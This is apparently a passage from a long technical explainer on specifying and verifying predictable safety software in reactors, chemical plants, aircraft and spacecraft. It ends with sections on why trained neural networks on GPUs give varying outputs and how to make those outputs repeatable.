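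The draft's "risky design practices" include interrupts, multitasking, dynamic scheduling and event-driven design. An interrupt suspends a program when an outside signal arrives. In multitasking, several programs take turns on a processor, and with dynamic scheduling the computer decides during operation which one runs next. An event-driven program runs when something changes. With any of these, the time a calculation takes can depend on what else is happening, and a lot happens during an accident. A program that runs in a fixed cycle has much the same workload during an accident as in normal operation.

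None of these practices is banned, but an applicant who uses one should explain how it will control the risk. The applicant should also list every non-deterministic delay and show that it is not part of a safety function and cannot delay one. In *Reviewing Real-Time Performance of Nuclear Reactor Safety Systems*, a 1993 study on which the guidance draws, Preckshot would accept dynamic scheduling if the proof that the system meets its deadlines is as rigorous as for a fixed schedule. Preckshot calls a system "predictable" if there are convincing arguments that it will meet its deadlines in all realistic situations. This definition requires bounded response time but not correct outputs.

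Timing tests can't cover every combination of loads, while analysis can cover them all but tends to predict extreme delays that could never occur. Under the NRC draft, applicants should therefore combine the two, and people independent of the designers should select the test conditions, partly at random and partly from the most demanding cases.

This guidance is based on IEEE 603, a standard for reactor safety systems whose 1991 edition is part of US regulations. It requires the designer to document the range and rate of change of each variable, and when protective action must start and finish. Once started, the action must run to completion even if the reading returns to normal. Operators must then reset the system deliberately.

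### Voting and shared faults

More channels make a missed trip less likely, but they also create more opportunities for a false one. False trips cost money and put stress on the plant, so designers require at least two votes. If each of four channels has a probability p of failing to respond, the system misses a trip only when three or four of them fail:

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

For p = 1%, this is about 4 × 10⁻⁶, or one missed trip in 250,000 demands. The next table compares this with other arrangements, assuming that each channel also has a 1% chance of tripping falsely and that all failures are independent.

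| Votes needed | Missed trip | False trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 of 2 | 0.01% | 2% |
| 2 of 2 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.0004% | 0.06% |

The 4 × 10⁻⁶ chance of a missed trip assumes that the channels fail independently. If 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables all four at once, such as a calibration mistake repeated on every channel, the chance of a shared failure is 1% of 1%, or 10⁻⁴. The chance of a missed trip then rises to about 1.04 × 10⁻⁴, which is 26 times higher. Adding a fifth or a tenth identical channel would barely help, because the shared fault would disable it too. When the channels run identical software, every design error in it is a shared fault, as on Ariane 5. The NRC's *Review Process for Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2016) warns that an error in shared code or data can defeat the redundancy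 of the hardware.

The traditional US requirement, the single-failure criterion, is that no single failure may prevent a trip. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2020), a draft since replaced, calls the analysis of single failures "deterministic". Here the word means that the analyst assumes the failure happens, however unlikely it is, and checks that the plant can withstand it. This meaning is unrelated to how the software behaves.

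This criterion doesn't cover a hidden software defect that disables every channel. The draft classes such defects as "beyond design basis" and lets applicants analyse the consequences using realistic estimates rather than deliberately pessimistic ones. Applicants who can't rule out such a defect must show that the plant as a whole would still cope with it. The draft describes four layers of defence: the normal controls, the trip system, the equipment that cools the core and contains radioactivity after an accident, and operators with their own displays and manual controls.

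Regulators ask for diversity because identical copies share their faults. US rules require it "to the extent practical", for example through different measured variables or different types of component. In Westinghouse plants, two or more kinds of measurement can usually detect the same accident. The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report*, for a French-designed reactor, describes two kinds of switch, breakers and contactors, either of which can cut power to the rods. If a second system of different design independently misses one demand in a hundred, the chance of a missed trip falls from about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶. But different designs do not always fail independently, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed for programs written separately from the same specification.

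### The Darlington tables

In the relay version of the Westinghouse system, the logic is in the wiring. According to the NRC manual, a plant with four coolant loops needs about 750 relays with 4,000 contacts. When a computer replaces the relays, reviewers need another way to check that the program meets the specification.

The Darlington nuclear station in Ontario has two independent shutdown systems, one that drops rods and one that injects a neutron-absorbing liquid, and both use software to determine when to trip. In the late 1980s, Canada's nuclear regulator was not satisfied that the programs were correct. Its adviser, the computer scientist David Parnas, recommended describing them in tables, a method he had helped develop for the software of a US Navy aircraft. One group of engineers wrote tables of the required behaviour, another derived tables from the code to record what each piece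 of the program computed, and a third compared the two sets. The station's owner later redesigned the software and used tables from the start.

A simplified table in this style, for one channel of the high-pressure trip, could be:

| Measured pressure, m (psi) | Channel output |
|---|---|
| m ≥ 2,385 | Trip |
| 2,375 < m < 2,385 | Same as in the previous cycle |
| m ≤ 2,375 | No trip |

The middle row stops the output from flickering when the pressure hovers around the setpoint. It also gives the channel a memory, so the specification must define the output when the computer starts up.

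Reviewers check that the rows cover every possible pressure and that no two rows overlap. If the first row read "m > 2,385", the table would have no output for exactly 2,385, and software could find this gap from the table alone. A table that passes both checks gives exactly one output for every combination of pressure and previous output, including those that nobody will ever test. This makes the specification unambiguous, and comparing the code with it establishes that the program gives the same outputs. The checks can't detect a wrong setpoint, so a table that used 2,385 would pass even if the safe value were 2,285.

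### Chemical plants

Chemical plants, refineries and similar sites follow IEC 61511, which adapts the general standard IEC 61508 to the process industries. The protection system, known in the standard as a safety instrumented system, consists of sensors, a computer called the logic solver, and "final elements", which are usually valves.

Suppose the tank from the earlier example contains a mixture that decomposes violently above 110 °C. The ordinary controller holds it at 80 °C. A safety system with its own sensors closes a separate valve in the steam pipe at 95 °C. If the two systems shared a sensor and it read 20 degrees too low, the controller would heat the tank to 100 °C while the safety system registered a normal 80 °C. IEC 61511 therefore requires enough separation that a fault in the control system can't compromise the safety system. This separation also makes it easier to try out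 a learned controller on a chemical column, because the automatic shutdowns, or trips, stay conventional.

Westinghouse reactors share some sensors between control and protection, but only through amplifiers that pass the signal one way. The NRC manual also requires that, if a failed protection sensor causes a disturbance, the system can still trip after a second, independent failure. With four channels, two working ones remain, which is enough to trip the reactor, whereas a two-out-of-three system would have only one left.

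The required SIL comes from a risk calculation. Suppose a control fault would overheat the tank once in ten years, operators fail to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and the company tolerates one explosion in 20,000 years. If q is the chance that the safety system fails on demand, then

0.1 × 0.1 × q = 1/20,000

and q = 0.005, or one failure in 200 demands. This falls within SIL 2.

The sensor, computer and valve together have to meet this target, and the valve alone can use up the whole allowance for failures. If the valve develops a hidden fault once in a hundred years on average, and the plant tests it every year, a fault goes unnoticed for about six months. The average chance that the valve is broken when needed is therefore 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which leaves no allowance for the sensor and the computer. Testing the valve twice a year halves this probability.

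Timing budgets in chemical plants are usually much looser than in a reactor. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) describes a refinery trip that closes a valve if the spray that cools the steam fails. The temperature sensor in its protective sleeve takes 5 to 40 seconds to respond and the valve takes 9 to 18 seconds to close, but the logic solver takes at most 1.5 seconds. The total is 15 to 60 seconds. Guidance from InstMC, a British professional body for measurement and control engineers, requires the combined response time of the sensor, logic and valve to be less than the time available before the hazard occurs, after subtracting any delay due to error in the trip setting. The equipment must still meet this limit at the end of its service life. A valve that closes in 12 seconds when new and slows by 3% of that time each year will take 15.6 seconds after ten years. A plant may therefore exceed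 a response-time limit that it met when it opened, even if the software never changes.

Engineers commonly write the logic as a cause-and-effect matrix. For the tank, part of it might be:

| Cause | Close steam valve | Stop feed pump | Sound alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature at or above 95 °C (2 of 3 sensors) | X | X | X |
| Level at or above 90% (2 of 3 sensors) | | X | X |
| Emergency button | X | X | X |

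Operators, process engineers and programmers can all read such a matrix, and testers can check it one cross at a time. It resembles the Darlington tables but specifies less. The crosses don't show whether the steam valve reopens when the temperature falls, or how long a reading must last before it triggers an action. Engineers have to add this information in notes or separate logic diagrams.

IEC 61511 also classifies programming languages by how much freedom they give. With a fixed program language, the user can only set parameters, such as the range of a sensor. A limited variability language lets the user connect ready-made functions, for example in diagrams that resemble relay circuits. A full variability language, such as C, lets a programmer write almost anything, and the standard refers developers to the requirements of IEC 61508 for its use. Plant engineers mostly use limited variability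 languages for safety logic. A diagram of connected functions without loops does nearly the same work in every cycle, so its running time is easy to bound. Engineers can also compare it with the matrix without knowing C.

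## How is the flight-control logic of aircraft and spacecraft specified?

An autopilot steers continuously and switches between tasks such as holding a heading and levelling off at a new altitude, whereas a reactor trip has only two outputs. Engineers therefore specify an autopilot in two parts. Control laws are formulas that turn measurements into steering commands, and mode logic selects which formula to use.

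### Control laws

A much simplified law for holding an altitude is

pitch = pitch for level flight + K(V) × (selected altitude − actual altitude)

The gain K depends on the airspeed V. An aircraft's rate of climb is roughly its speed times its climb angle, so the same change of pitch has twice the effect at twice the speed. Suppose designers want an aircraft that is 100 feet too low to climb at 10 feet per second. The law then needs these gains:

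| Airspeed | Gain K | Extra pitch when 100 ft too low |
|---|---|---|
| 300 ft/s | 0.019° per foot | 1.9° |
| 450 ft/s | 0.013° per foot | 1.3° |
| 600 ft/s | 0.0095° per foot | 0.95° |

The software interpolates the gains between these speeds. Engineers call this method gain scheduling. A second control law moves the elevator until the aircraft reaches the commanded pitch, and its gains fall even faster as speed increases. At the same air density, doubling the speed quadruples the force from a given elevator angle, so the elevator has to move only about a quarter as far for the same effect.

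Engineers still have to show that the aircraft is stable at every speed in the table and at the speeds in between, but the control law's commands are as predictable as the tank controller's.

### Mode logic

Miller, Tribble and colleagues (2003), in *Flight Guidance System Requirements Specification*, wrote out the mode logic of a typical regional jet as a realistic example for trying out verification methods. Whenever the autopilot is on, exactly one lateral mode and one vertical mode must be active. One vertical mode, Altitude Select, levels the aircraft off at an altitude that the pilot has dialled in. In outline, it works like this:

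| Current state | Condition | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared | Altitude Hold, Vertical Approach and Go Around are all inactive | Armed |
| Armed | The aircraft is close enough to start levelling off, given its climb or descent rate | Capture |
| Capture | The aircraft reaches the selected altitude | Track |
| Capture or track | The pilot selects a new altitude, turns the pitch wheel or activates another vertical mode | Cleared |
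| Any | Altitude Hold, Vertical Approach or Go Around becomes active | Cleared |

While Altitude Select is armed, another mode flies the climb or descent. If the pilot dials in a new altitude while the aircraft is tracking the old one, Altitude Hold takes over and keeps the aircraft level.

The software reads its inputs at intervals, so two of them can change between readings. Suppose an aircraft gets close enough to 10,000 feet to start levelling off in the same cycle that the pilot changes the selected altitude to 12,000. If the software responded to the aircraft nearing 10,000 feet, the aircraft would level off at an altitude the pilot had just cancelled.

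Miller and colleagues resolve such conflicts by ranking the events. The software acts on the highest-ranked event and discards most of the others. If one pilot presses the go-around button just as the other switches the steering display on or off, the software acts only on the go-around. Discarding a capture condition could let the aircraft fly through its target altitude, so Miller and colleagues gave these conditions the lowest rank, and the software checks whether the condition is true, not whether it has just become true. In the example, it checks again in the next cycle, now using 12,000 feet, and the climb continues.

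The developers at first ranked all events in a single list. Formal verification then showed that some events could safely take effect together. For example, pressing the heading button affects only lateral modes, while pressing the altitude-hold button affects only vertical ones. They believed nobody could have confirmed this without automated proof tools.

Mode logic can be predictable for engineers but still surprise pilots. *Detecting Mode Confusion Through Formal Modeling and Analysis* (Miller and Potts, 1999) cites an MIT study of 184 incidents in which crews had misunderstood or lost track of the active mode. Vertical navigation accounted for 74% of the errors. In the paper's example system, turning the pitch wheel changes the mode in some situations but not in others. Miller and Potts mathematically defined such sources of confusion, including crew inputs that have no effect, and used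 a proof tool to search the logic for them.

### Synchronous languages

Control engineers drew their systems as block diagrams long before a computer could run the diagrams directly. Halbwachs, Caspi and colleagues (1991), in *The Synchronous Data Flow Programming Language LUSTRE*, describe a language that closely follows such diagrams. In every cycle, a Lustre program reads its inputs, computes and writes its outputs. Each variable stands for a sequence of values, usually one per cycle. The tank controller takes two equations:

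command = 2 * error + I

I = 30 -> pre(I + 0.5 * error)

"Pre" means the value from the previous cycle, and the part before the arrow is the value for the first cycle. Errors of 4, 2 and 4 give commands of 38, 36 and 41, as in the original table.

The equations can be written in any order because each variable has exactly one equation and the compiler works out which to calculate first. In most languages, a programmer could assign a value to the same variable in two places, and the result would depend on which assignment ran last.

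SCADE is an industrial tool based on Lustre, which a French laboratory and a software company started in the mid-1990s with support from Airbus and the electrical manufacturer Merlin Gerin. Colaço, Pagano and Pouzet, in *Scade 6*, describe four checks that its compiler makes before it generates any code:

- The type check ensures that every function gets the right kind of data and that no access to an array falls outside it.
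- The clock check ensures that each calculation has its inputs available in the cycle in which it runs.
- The causality check rejects variables that depend on their own current value. For a true-or-false variable, the equation x = not x has no solution, and x = x has two.
- The initialization check rejects a program if its output could depend on a memory that nobody has set. Without the "30 ->", the tank controller would fail this check.

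A program that passes all four has exactly one output for each sequence of inputs. SCADE also lets engineers draw state machines, which make at most one transition per cycle. If two transitions from the same state are possible, the software takes the one listed first. The compiler therefore always resolves the kind of conflict that Miller and colleagues had to settle with a manual ranking, but engineers still have to list the transitions in the right order.

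These languages assume that the program finishes each cycle before the next inputs arrive. Engineers have to confirm this for the actual computer, but the languages make that check easier. Like the function diagrams used in chemical plants, the code that Halbwachs and colleagues describe has no loops within a cycle. SCADE 6 generates loops for arrays, but their lengths are fixed when the program is compiled.

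The four checks don't test whether the program does what the tank or the aircraft needs. If an engineer typed a minus sign instead of the plus in the command equation, the program would still pass.

SCADE's code generator is developed to the strictest safety standards, so its users don't have to check the generated code against their model. According to Colaço and colleagues, about a hundred level A avionics systems have used SCADE. They also describe Vélus, a prototype compiler for the core of the SCADE language, with a computer-checked proof that the machine code does the same as the source program.

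### One requirement under DO-178C

Aviation regulators usually judge software by DO-178C, which requires traceability in both directions. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that at level A, every system requirement must trace through high-level and low-level software requirements to code and tests, and every piece of code must trace back to a requirement. Code without a requirement counts against the applicant even if it works correctly. No weight in a learned component traces back to a requirement in this way.

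For the step from "armed" to "capture", an invented and shortened trace might be:

| Item | Content | Traces back to |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement S7 | The autopilot shall level the aircraft off at the selected altitude. | Aircraft functions |
| High-level requirement H12 | When Altitude Select is armed and the aircraft is approaching the selected altitude, the software shall start to level off early enough to limit vertical acceleration to 1.6 ft/s², and at least 50 ft before that altitude. | S7 |
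| Low-level requirement L31 | In each cycle, if the mode is armed, and d ≤ v²/3.2 or d ≤ 50, set the mode to capture. | H12 |
| Code | if armed and (d <= v\*v/3.2 or d <= 50) then mode := capture | L31 |
| Test T88 | Armed, d = 300, v = 32: expect capture. | L31 |

Here d is the distance to the selected altitude in feet, and v is the vertical speed in feet per second. The expression v²/3.2 is the standard stopping distance, v²/(2a), with a deceleration a of 1.6 feet per second squared. At 32 feet per second, the aircraft needs 320 feet to level off.

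The code's decision has the form "A and (B or C)". Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but level A software needs only enough tests for modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). In its basic form, this means showing for each condition that changing it alone changes the outcome. Four tests are enough:

| Test | A: armed | B: d ≤ v²/3.2 | C: d ≤ 50 | Situation | Capture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
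| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | 300 ft away at 32 ft/s | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | The same, but not armed | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | 500 ft away at 32 ft/s | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | 40 ft away at 8 ft/s | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. In each pair, the outcome changes.

NASA's *Multi-condition Software Requirements* gives the general rule that modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) needs n + 1 tests for n conditions, while testing every combination needs 2ⁿ. The difference matters because some decisions have many conditions. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) reports a count of about 20,000 logical expressions in level A software from five airborne systems. Four-fifths had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. At 100 tests per second, testing every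 combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC needs as few as 37 tests.

These four tests would catch the error of writing "and" instead of "or", because test 1 would fail. But they would miss a misplaced bracket. The expression "(A and B) or C" gives the same four results, although it would make an aircraft level off within 50 feet of the selected altitude even when the mode isn't armed. Replacing test 2 with "not armed, 40 feet away at 8 feet per second" would expose the error, and the new set also satisfies MC/DC. Two sets of tests can therefore both satisfy MC/DC but find different errors.

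L31 also contains a mistake that MC/DC can't reveal. Squaring v removes its sign, so an aircraft 300 feet from the selected altitude and moving away from it at 32 feet per second would start to capture, even though H12 applies only to an aircraft that is approaching. All four tests pass because the code matches L31, and MC/DC only measures coverage of conditions that are in the code. To find such mistakes, people have to review the low-level requirements against the high-level ones and test the software against both.

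Hayhurst and colleagues therefore insist that testers derive their tests from the requirements and use coverage only to see which parts of the code those tests missed. A gap can mean that a test is missing, that a requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there. Coverage is far less informative for a neural network, which runs nearly the same instructions for every input.

The test coverage DO-178C requires depends on the software's assurance level. Levels A to C require tests that execute every statement. Levels A and B also require tests in which every decision comes out both true and false, and only level A requires MC/DC. Hayhurst and colleagues describe these requirements in the earlier edition, DO-178B, and DO-178C keeps them. NASA requires MC/DC for all its safety-critical software unless a project gets a waiver.

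### Timing on shared computers

To guarantee a bounded response time, engineers need the worst-case execution time (WCET) of each program, an upper bound on how long it can take on given hardware. Suppose an autopilot program spends 120 microseconds (µs) on control laws, then takes one of two mode-logic branches lasting 80 or 200 µs, then runs a filter ten times at 15 µs each. Its WCET is 120 + 200 + 150 = 470 µs.

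Finding the longest path through the code is usually easier than timing its pieces, and especially easy for a neural network with few branches. Timing is harder because an instruction can take many times longer than usual if its data is not in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. As with reactor software, analysis tends to overestimate the delay and tests can miss the worst case, so engineers who rely on measurements add a margin.

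Airliners often run several programs on one computer. ARINC 653, a standard for avionics operating systems, keeps the programs apart by giving each its own memory and fixed time windows in a repeating schedule. In a 50-millisecond schedule, the autopilot might run from 0 to 5 ms and again from 25 to 30 ms, with navigation and maintenance programs in between. If the maintenance program gets stuck, it uses up only its own time. If a sensor value arrives just after the autopilot has read its inputs, the autopilot reads it about 25 ms later and issues the new command within 30 ms of the value's arrival.

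Messages between computers need a time limit too. On ordinary Ethernet, several computers can send so much at once that messages queue for a long time or get lost. AFDX, a version of Ethernet that Airbus developed for the A380, gives each stream a maximum message size and a minimum interval between messages, and the network's switches discard anything beyond that allowance. If 50 streams share a 100 Mbit/s link and no message is longer than 500 bytes, each message takes at most 40 µs to send. Even the last message in the queue then gets through within 2 ms, provided no stream has more than one message waiting.

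Multicore processors undermine this separation because their cores share memory and the connections to it. Suppose the autopilot program reads main memory 2,000 times per cycle, and at each read it may have to wait 0.1 µs for each of three other cores. These waits can add 600 µs per cycle, which raises the WCET from 470 to 1,070 µs even though the program is unchanged.

The European guidance on multicore processors, AMC 20-193, applies to software at levels A to C. For levels A and B, EASA expects manufacturers to identify every channel through which programs on different cores can interfere with each other, and to verify the measures they take against it. If they can show that no program ever exceeds its allotted time, whatever the other cores are doing, they may test each program and determine its worst-case execution time separately. Otherwise, they have to use the actual chip, with all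 the software running, to test the programs that interference can affect. EASA considers simulation less reliable here because the interference happens inside the chip maker's proprietary mechanisms.

The guidance doesn't cover systems that move programs between cores during flight, although a manufacturer may be able to justify switching between a few configurations approved in advance. It also excludes simultaneous multithreading, in which one core runs several programs at once. The FAA explains in the American version that neither industry nor regulators have enough experience with it. *Towards a multi-core certification Job-Aid for AMC 20-193* (Sharp, Standish and colleagues, 2026) reports that multi-core processors still pose challenges in the most critical aerospace systems.

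### The Space Shuttle's first countdown

An aircraft or a returning spacecraft has to keep flying after a failure, whereas a reactor can shut down. The Space Shuttle therefore had to remain fully operational after one failure and return safely after a second. Garman (1981) explains in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* that voting takes three computers, so the Shuttle needed four in order to vote after losing one. All four ran the same software, so a fifth ran a backup program written by a different company in case a software error disabled the other four together.

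The four primary computers had to hold identical data, bit for bit, so they used the scheduled time of the next task in their queue as the current time, rather than reading their clocks. If they had read their clocks, an instruction to fire a charge in the first cycle after 3:00 could have been carried out in different cycles, because one computer might read 2:59.999 and another 3:00.001. The queue time was the same in every computer, and it was always close to the true time because hundreds of tasks started every second.

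On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the Shuttle's scheduled first launch, the crew switched on the backup computer, and it failed to synchronize with the primary computers. It was supposed to follow the flight by monitoring the data that the primary computers requested from the sensors. To protect itself from a failing primary system, it ignored any data line on which a request arrived at an unexpected time. Some requests were coming one cycle early, so it ignored two of the four groups of lines.

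The error had happened 30 hours earlier, when the first primary computer started. That computer calculated a future starting time for its regular tasks, in step with the Shuttle's telemetry. The software would use the real clock if the task queue was empty, as it should have been at this point. But two years earlier, programmers had added a routine that put an entry in the queue. About a year later, they lengthened a delay in this routine to fix another problem, which moved the entry further into the future. If the computer started at the wrong moment, it used this entry's time as the current time and calculated that its planned starting time had already passed. The operating system then postponed nearly all its tasks by one cycle. A few tasks that didn't depend on this calculation ran on time, so they appeared to be early.

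The chance of this was 1 in 67 per start. Testers would have needed about 200 starts from scratch to have a 95% chance of seeing it, but most simulations skipped the start-up to save time. Garman writes that the fault apparently occurred once in a laboratory, about four months before the flight. Nobody traced it, and a tester who tried again would probably have seen a normal start.

The four primary computers agreed throughout because they all followed the same wrong schedule. The fault was also repeatable given the exact moment of start-up, but nobody had counted that moment as an input. A correct schedule would stay correct, so engineers could restart the computers, check the timing and launch on 12 April. They found the full explanation about eight hours after lift-off.

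The two programs also scheduled their tasks differently. The backup gave each task a fixed share of every cycle, as ARINC 653 does for whole programs. The primary software always ran the most important task first and delayed or skipped others when it was overloaded. Garman thinks the backup's approach may be easier to validate, but that the primary's better tolerates faults and unexpected workloads. Under a fixed schedule, an unplanned overload can leave an essential task unfinished.

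### Command sequences and safe mode

Spacecraft far from Earth also need to act without help, because a radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars. Controllers usually send a command sequence, a list of commands with the time each should run. They can rehearse the whole list on the ground first, so the plan is highly predictable as long as nothing fails.

To handle failures, engineers write fault protection, a set of monitors with a prepared response to each problem. One rule might switch off a spacecraft's scientific instruments if the battery voltage stays below 26 volts for five readings in a row. Requiring five readings prevents a single bad one from interrupting the mission, but it delays the response. Rules can conflict, as when one turns on a heater to keep a fuel line from freezing while another limits power use. Engineers have to decide in advance which rule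 takes priority, as they do in an autopilot's mode logic.

If the spacecraft can't identify the problem, or the prepared responses don't solve it, it enters safe mode. It stops the command sequence, turns off everything it doesn't need, points its solar panels at the Sun and waits for instructions. Under NASA's software engineering requirements, NPR 7150.2, safety-critical software must start up in a known safe state, be able to return the system to one, and reject out-of-order commands that could cause a hazard. The European space standard ECSS-E-ST-40C requires full MC/DC only for its most critical software category. For the other categories, the customer and supplier agree on whether to require it.

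Safe mode can be dangerous during some manoeuvres. A spacecraft arriving at a planet has to fire its engine at the right time to enter orbit, and if it stopped to wait for instructions, it would fly past. For these manoeuvres, engineers disable many of the usual fault responses and prepare the computers to restart quickly and resume the sequence where it broke off.

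## Does a trained neural network give the same output, on time, every time?

A frozen network is a fixed arithmetic function. Here is an invented one that sets the tank's steam valve from the temperature error e and the rise in temperature r since the last sample:

h₁ = max(0, 2e − r)

h₂ = max(0, e − 3r)

command = 30 + 1.5h₁ + 2h₂

If the tank is 4 °C too cold and has warmed by 2 °C, then h₁ is 6, h₂ is 0 and the valve goes to 39%. Nothing in the three lines is random or depends on the date, so these inputs give 39% every time.

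Real networks have many more units, arranged in layers. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) defines a feed-forward network as a set of layers connected without loops, so the whole network is a single function of its inputs. A recurrent network feeds some of its outputs back in, which gives it a memory like the tank controller's integral.

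A computer only approximates this function, because it rounds. The approximation can change even when the function doesn't.

### Why outputs vary in practice

Some variation is deliberate. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the program running it usually picks one at random using those probabilities. Many controllers trained by reinforcement learning also pick actions partly at random, so that they try new ones during training. Engineers can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable output.

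Most of the remaining variation comes from rounding. The common 32-bit format for fractions keeps 24 binary digits, so near 100 million it can hold only multiples of 8. The order of a sum therefore matters, as it did in four-digit arithmetic:

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) = 10⁸ − 10⁸ = 0

In the second line, −10⁸ + 1 should be −99,999,999, but the nearest number the format can hold is −100,000,000, so the 1 disappears.

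One unit of a network may add thousands of products, and a graphics processor (GPU) splits such a sum among many threads that run at the same time. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages: each thread adds its own share, small groups of threads combine their results, and then the groups combine theirs. Changing the number of threads changes which numbers are added together first, and so changes the rounding.

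Parallel sums can still be repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* includes a test that multiplies the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and gets identical bits each time. The output varies between runs only if the order of the additions changes. In some routines, threads add their partial sums to a shared total as soon as they finish, so the order depends on which threads finish first.

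Language models rarely use such routines. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the programmer Willison, instead attributes their varying answers to the changing load on the servers. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the GPU divides up its sums. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. A summary on OpenAI's developer forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers. A controller that always processes one set of readings at a time doesn't have this problem, because its batch size never changes.

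The choice of software routine can also change the output. Libraries contain several routines, called kernels, for the same multiplication, and some programs time the candidates and keep the fastest. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran such a search for nine typical matrix shapes on three types of GPU. The search chose the same kernel configuration on all three types for only three of the shapes. When they repeated it on a single GPU, the choice changed for one of the nine shapes because the fastest candidates were nearly tied. A system that runs this search at start-up could therefore give slightly different outputs after a restart, even with the same model, inputs and hardware.

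Engineers may not know which kernels they are using. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026), Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra describe requesting a particular set of kernels on a small computer. The software accepted the request without an error but used a different set.

Processors also differ in their arithmetic. Some compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two, and Donaghy and colleagues note that Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give a short sum on which two NVIDIA GPUs disagree:

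65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001

The exact answer is 0.002. The A100 returns 0.0020 and the L40S returns 0.

These differences are common. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra cite earlier work in which the same program ran the same image-recognition network on 75 computers with x86 processors (the kind in most PCs) and produced up to 26 different versions of the output. Cooper and colleagues gave three language models four sets of problems on three types of GPU, always taking the most probable token. Depending on the model and the problems, between 31% and 100% of the answers differed between at least two of the GPUs.

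They also found a source of variation unrelated to arithmetic. One model's software inserted the current date into every prompt. When a test ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of the prompts seemed to show a difference between GPUs, but the cause was the changed date, which nobody had counted as an input.

### From a rounding error to a different action

Suppose a network gives a score between 0 and 1 for how vigorously the mixture in the tank is reacting, and a program opens a cooling valve for ten seconds whenever the score is at least 0.5. Two computers, each controlling its own tank, receive identical readings but add the products in different orders. One gets 0.5 and the other gets 0.49999997, the next lower number in the 32-bit format, so only the first opens its valve. If ten seconds of cooling lowers the temperature by 0.4 °C, the computers' next readings differ by that amount, which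 is far more than a rounding error, and the two runs follow different paths from then on.

This is often harmless. The uncooled tank gets slightly warmer, its score passes 0.5 in the next cycle and its valve opens ten seconds late. Feedback loops are designed to correct much larger disturbances. The difference matters more when the action is hard to reverse, such as a reactor trip, or when the two computers are redundant channels for the same valve. In the second case, one computer commands "open" and the other "closed", although neither is faulty. Designers can avoid a false alarm by comparing the scores, with a small tolerance, instead of the commands. An investigator who replays a flight on a different processor may also get a different action at a near tie, and from then on the recorded readings no longer match the replayed controller's actions.

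Conventional software can have the same problem wherever it compares a calculated value with a limit. But a trip equation with four terms has few roundings, and its designers know where the limit is.

How often a decision flips depends on how often it is nearly tied. Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between a language model's two highest-scoring tokens. Changing the hardware can flip the model's choice only if it shifts this gap by more than the size of the gap. About 1% of the gaps were smaller than 0.1 on the model's logarithmic scale, and about one in 10,000 was smaller than 0.001. Switching between types of GPU typically shifted the gap by 0.06 in 16-bit arithmetic, and by a few hundred-thousandths when an existing method did the calculations in 32 bits. With that method, at most 0.51% of the answers differed.

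Below 0.1, the share of gaps smaller than a given size was nearly proportional to that size. Ten times more precision therefore made flips about ten times rarer, but no increase in precision eliminated them. These rates may not hold for a controller, but the same arithmetic applies. If one decision in a million is close enough to flip, a controller that makes 20 decisions per second will make such a decision about every 14 hours.

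### Making outputs repeatable

The simplest way to make the output repeatable in an aircraft or industrial plant is to run the same compiled program on the same type of processor, using a single thread, so that it adds numbers in the same order each time. This is easier for a manufacturer who controls the hardware than for a company that serves a model from whatever GPUs are available.

The on-board output may still differ slightly from what the developers saw during training. According to Gauffriau and colleagues, the draft of ARP 6983, an aviation standard for machine learning, aims at "semantics preservation", meaning that the installed model should exactly reproduce the trained model's behaviour. They ran a network on 100 random inputs, both in PyTorch, a popular training program, and in their own code on an embedded GPU. The outputs differed by about one ten-millionth on average. They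 could not remove the difference because they couldn't find out which algorithm PyTorch had used.

Ambiguous descriptions of a network can cause larger errors. For example, a max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image, and developers can pad the image's edges first. Keras adds this padding on the right and at the bottom, whereas PyTorch adds it on all sides. Copying the layer from one program to the other therefore shifts the patches and changes the function the network computes. Gauffriau and colleagues therefore recommend describing networks in a format that gives every operation a public mathematical definition.

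Developers who need identical results on different GPUs can fix the order of additions in every sum. Cooper and colleagues did this for the matrix multiplications that make up most of a language model. In their kernels, the order depends only on the dimensions of the matrices. The kernels also avoid the GPU's fast matrix units, whose internal rounding is undocumented. Seven test multiplications gave identical bits on all three types of GPU tested. In the full test, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and problem set showed no differences. In the twelfth, one answer differed because one step of the model used the manufacturer's own kernel.

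Fixing the order of addition usually slows computation, but by how much varies widely. Yang and colleagues report that kernels designed to work the same way at any batch size lose about 20% of their multiplication speed. According to the developer forum, such kernels reduced the 80 different answers to one. Intel warns that the reproducible mode of its mathematical library can more than halve the speed. Yang and colleagues modified a GPU compiler to enforce one order of addition, and 19 of the 27 kernels they tested stayed within 10% of their unrestricted speed.

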